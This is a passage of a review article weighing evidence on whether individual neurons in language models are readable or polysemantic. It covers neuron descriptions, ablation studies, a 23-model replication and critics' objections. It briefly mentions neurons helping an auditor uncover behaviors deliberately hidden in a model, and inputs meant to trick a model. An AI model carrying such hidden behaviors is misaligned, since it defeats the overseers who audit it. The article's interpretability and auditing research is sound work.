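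AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. A separate model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. If it made false positives and false negatives equally often, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 19, which is strong evidence. But strong firing is rare, and if a neuron fires in one passage in a hundred, it would fire in only about 16% of the passages the model flagged. Random text is also an easy comparison, because a description that says "the Titanic" will do well against recipes and sports reports even if the neuron responds to every kind of ship.

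Another test combined a description with an intervention. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues put back activations simulated from the description alone, and in the high range this recovered 73% of the recoverable damage, which a vague label would not do. They also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That is impressive, but it raises the same worry as Geirhos's examples, because an input can drive a neuron beyond its normal range without showing what the neuron does on ordinary text.

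The paper includes random-direction baselines, the control that Bolukbasi and colleagues used on BERT, where arbitrary mixtures of neurons looked just as meaningful as single neurons. The number of modes per neuron needs the same comparison. If arbitrary mixtures had just as few modes, there would be no special reason to treat neurons as the units of the computation, even if they were perfectly readable.

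Tigges and colleagues also published an online atlas of neurons. Readers who distrust the Colorado example can look at others, which they couldn't do with the dog circuit in *Zoom In*.

### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows program, studied what neurons output. A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated inputs may still add a single meaning to the running total. One neuron, for example, writes "John" for both a password-cracking tool and an evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

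The researchers tested their interpretations of neurons by switching neurons off and by moving a neuron's output to other layers, where it usually kept roughly the same meaning. They also studied facts that seem to be spread over many neurons. Making a model get such a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so a neuron can pass one test and fail the other. If someone used the "John" neuron to detect password-cracking, every discussion of the Gospel of John would set off a false alarm. The neuron is polysemantic for that purpose, no matter how consistent its output is.

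Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons were about as good as trained methods for steering a model, which depends on what a neuron writes. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had hidden in a model. These results don't require most neurons to be readable, because the user only needs to find a few good ones.

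### Twenty-three other models

In November 2026 inneratom-ai repeated the test of switching off weak activations, using 23 open models. Some of them lack the mixture-of-experts design of Goodfire's example, in which a component called the router sends each token to a few blocks out of many. inneratom-ai allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in error and counted how many neurons had to stay on.

| Family | Range of model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
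|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion weights | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of the neurons they have. In Gemma 3, that share falls by less than half while the total number of neurons in the model grows 36-fold. Both camps can therefore cite an accurate trend from the same data.

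The study also counted the neurons again in the model that Goodfire had tested. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks, or 7.8%, and left one always-on block untouched. With that block included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If neurons are selected from all the active ones on equal terms, the model needs 12%. Goodfire's qualitative point still holds, but the most quoted number depended on which neurons were included in the denominator.

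Another check compared two ways of grouping tokens in two mixture-of-experts models. Neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering program grouped the tokens as when the router did, so much of their apparent selectivity came from grouping the tokens first. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of block depends less on which token it is.

None of this shows that neurons are unreadable, despite the study's title, *LLMs are not already clean*. A model could use 286,000 neurons on one token, and each could have a clear job. But nobody could read that many for every token of an answer, so a person needs a way to pick out the ones that matter for a particular question. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for the task of choosing a verb form. In January 2026, months before Cammarata's essay, they reported that neurons are as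 sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

### The critics

MIT Technology Review collected the best-known objections, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. That was a reasonable verdict on the essay, which its author called a working hypothesis. It fits the November papers less well, because they include an experiment that recovered 73% of the damage from a missing neuron.

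Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. His number and Cammarata's could both be right, because a label for each neuron doesn't explain what neurons do together. If 286,000 neurons are active on a token, they form about 41 billion pairs, and the labels don't show which pairs matter. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata accepts part of this argument and says that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

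Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK reports that he also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. His own team had already begun to judge methods by whether they help with a task, and by that standard a count of readable neurons is not a result until someone uses them. Shone and Dunlap answer Nanda better with their detectors and audits than with the 90% figure.

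testingthewaters (2026) raised a different objection in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asking which documents Goodfire had used. The post listed kinds of text on which the descriptions might fail, such as gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, system prompts and attempts to trick the model. These are the cases in which people most need an explanation. BERT's neuron 221 had a clear but different meaning in each of three text collections, so we can't assume that descriptions that are good on ordinary text will hold for these inputs. A 2.9% average rise in error could also hide a large rise on rare inputs.

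Older networks also provide some evidence against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components were more complete and easier for people to understand. Cammarata could reply that early designs were messy and later ones aren't, which would make this result compatible with his account.

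Commercial interests may also have affected how the claim spread. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. That is a reason to value outside replications, though it doesn't affect whether the V shape is right.

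### Superposition somewhere else

A network with readable neurons could still use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the running total that layers share but not in the neurons. The running total needs more compression because every layer has to communicate through it. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method that found fewer working parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. On this view, the 2022 toy-network results hold for storage, but people were wrong to apply them to computation.

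This compromise leaves a problem for reading circuits. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that even a perfect set of readable parts has to communicate through a space with fewer dimensions than there are parts. How strongly two parts connect depends on how much the direction one writes overlaps with the direction the other reads. Two unrelated directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, not zero. With enough parts, some unrelated pairs will appear strongly connected even though they are never active together.

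A diagram drawn from the weights could therefore show connections that have no effect, even if every neuron in it is labeled correctly. In August 2026, Turner and colleagues still regarded neurons as polysemantic, but their argument about connections doesn't depend on that.

### What the claims now rest on

The dispute has moved well beyond its two original pictures. Some of the claims have now been tested broadly, but others still depend on a famous example.

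| Claim | Evidence | Cases behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes | New synthetic images and examples | One neuron, chosen because it was famous |
| The "dog" neurons detect objects that face forward | Gradient tracing and ablation | One circuit, the only one that *Zoom In* presented as superposition |
| A network short of neurons merges related concepts | Retraining | All 10 neurons of one layer, and models over a 300-fold range of sizes |
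| About 90% of poles have one main job | Preliminary audits | Neurons in Qwen3-32B, with adjustable thresholds |
| Weak activations matter little on average | Switching them off | Whole models, 23 of them in the outside study |
| A neuron rarely writes two unrelated concepts at once | Reading outputs, with interventions | A sample of cases |

The claims in the last two rows are the most secure, and they don't include the claim that a person can read 90% of a model's neurons. No independent count has confirmed that figure yet. inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to test it, but the study's value will depend on what readers see alongside the neurons. If readers who don't know the source of each example accept 88% of neuron poles, 85% of random directions and 80% of neurons from an untrained network, Cammarata's estimate will look almost exactly right but will be hardly any evidence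 that training made the neurons clean.

Defenders of superposition would also need to find a second circuit in a trained network where a concept loses its own neuron, spreads over unrelated ones, and is read back by a later neuron that stops working when researchers disturb the mixture. As far as Cammarata knows, nobody has published one in six years. How much this counts against the theory depends on how many people looked, since most of the field stopped tracing circuits through neurons after 2020 and trained autoencoders instead.
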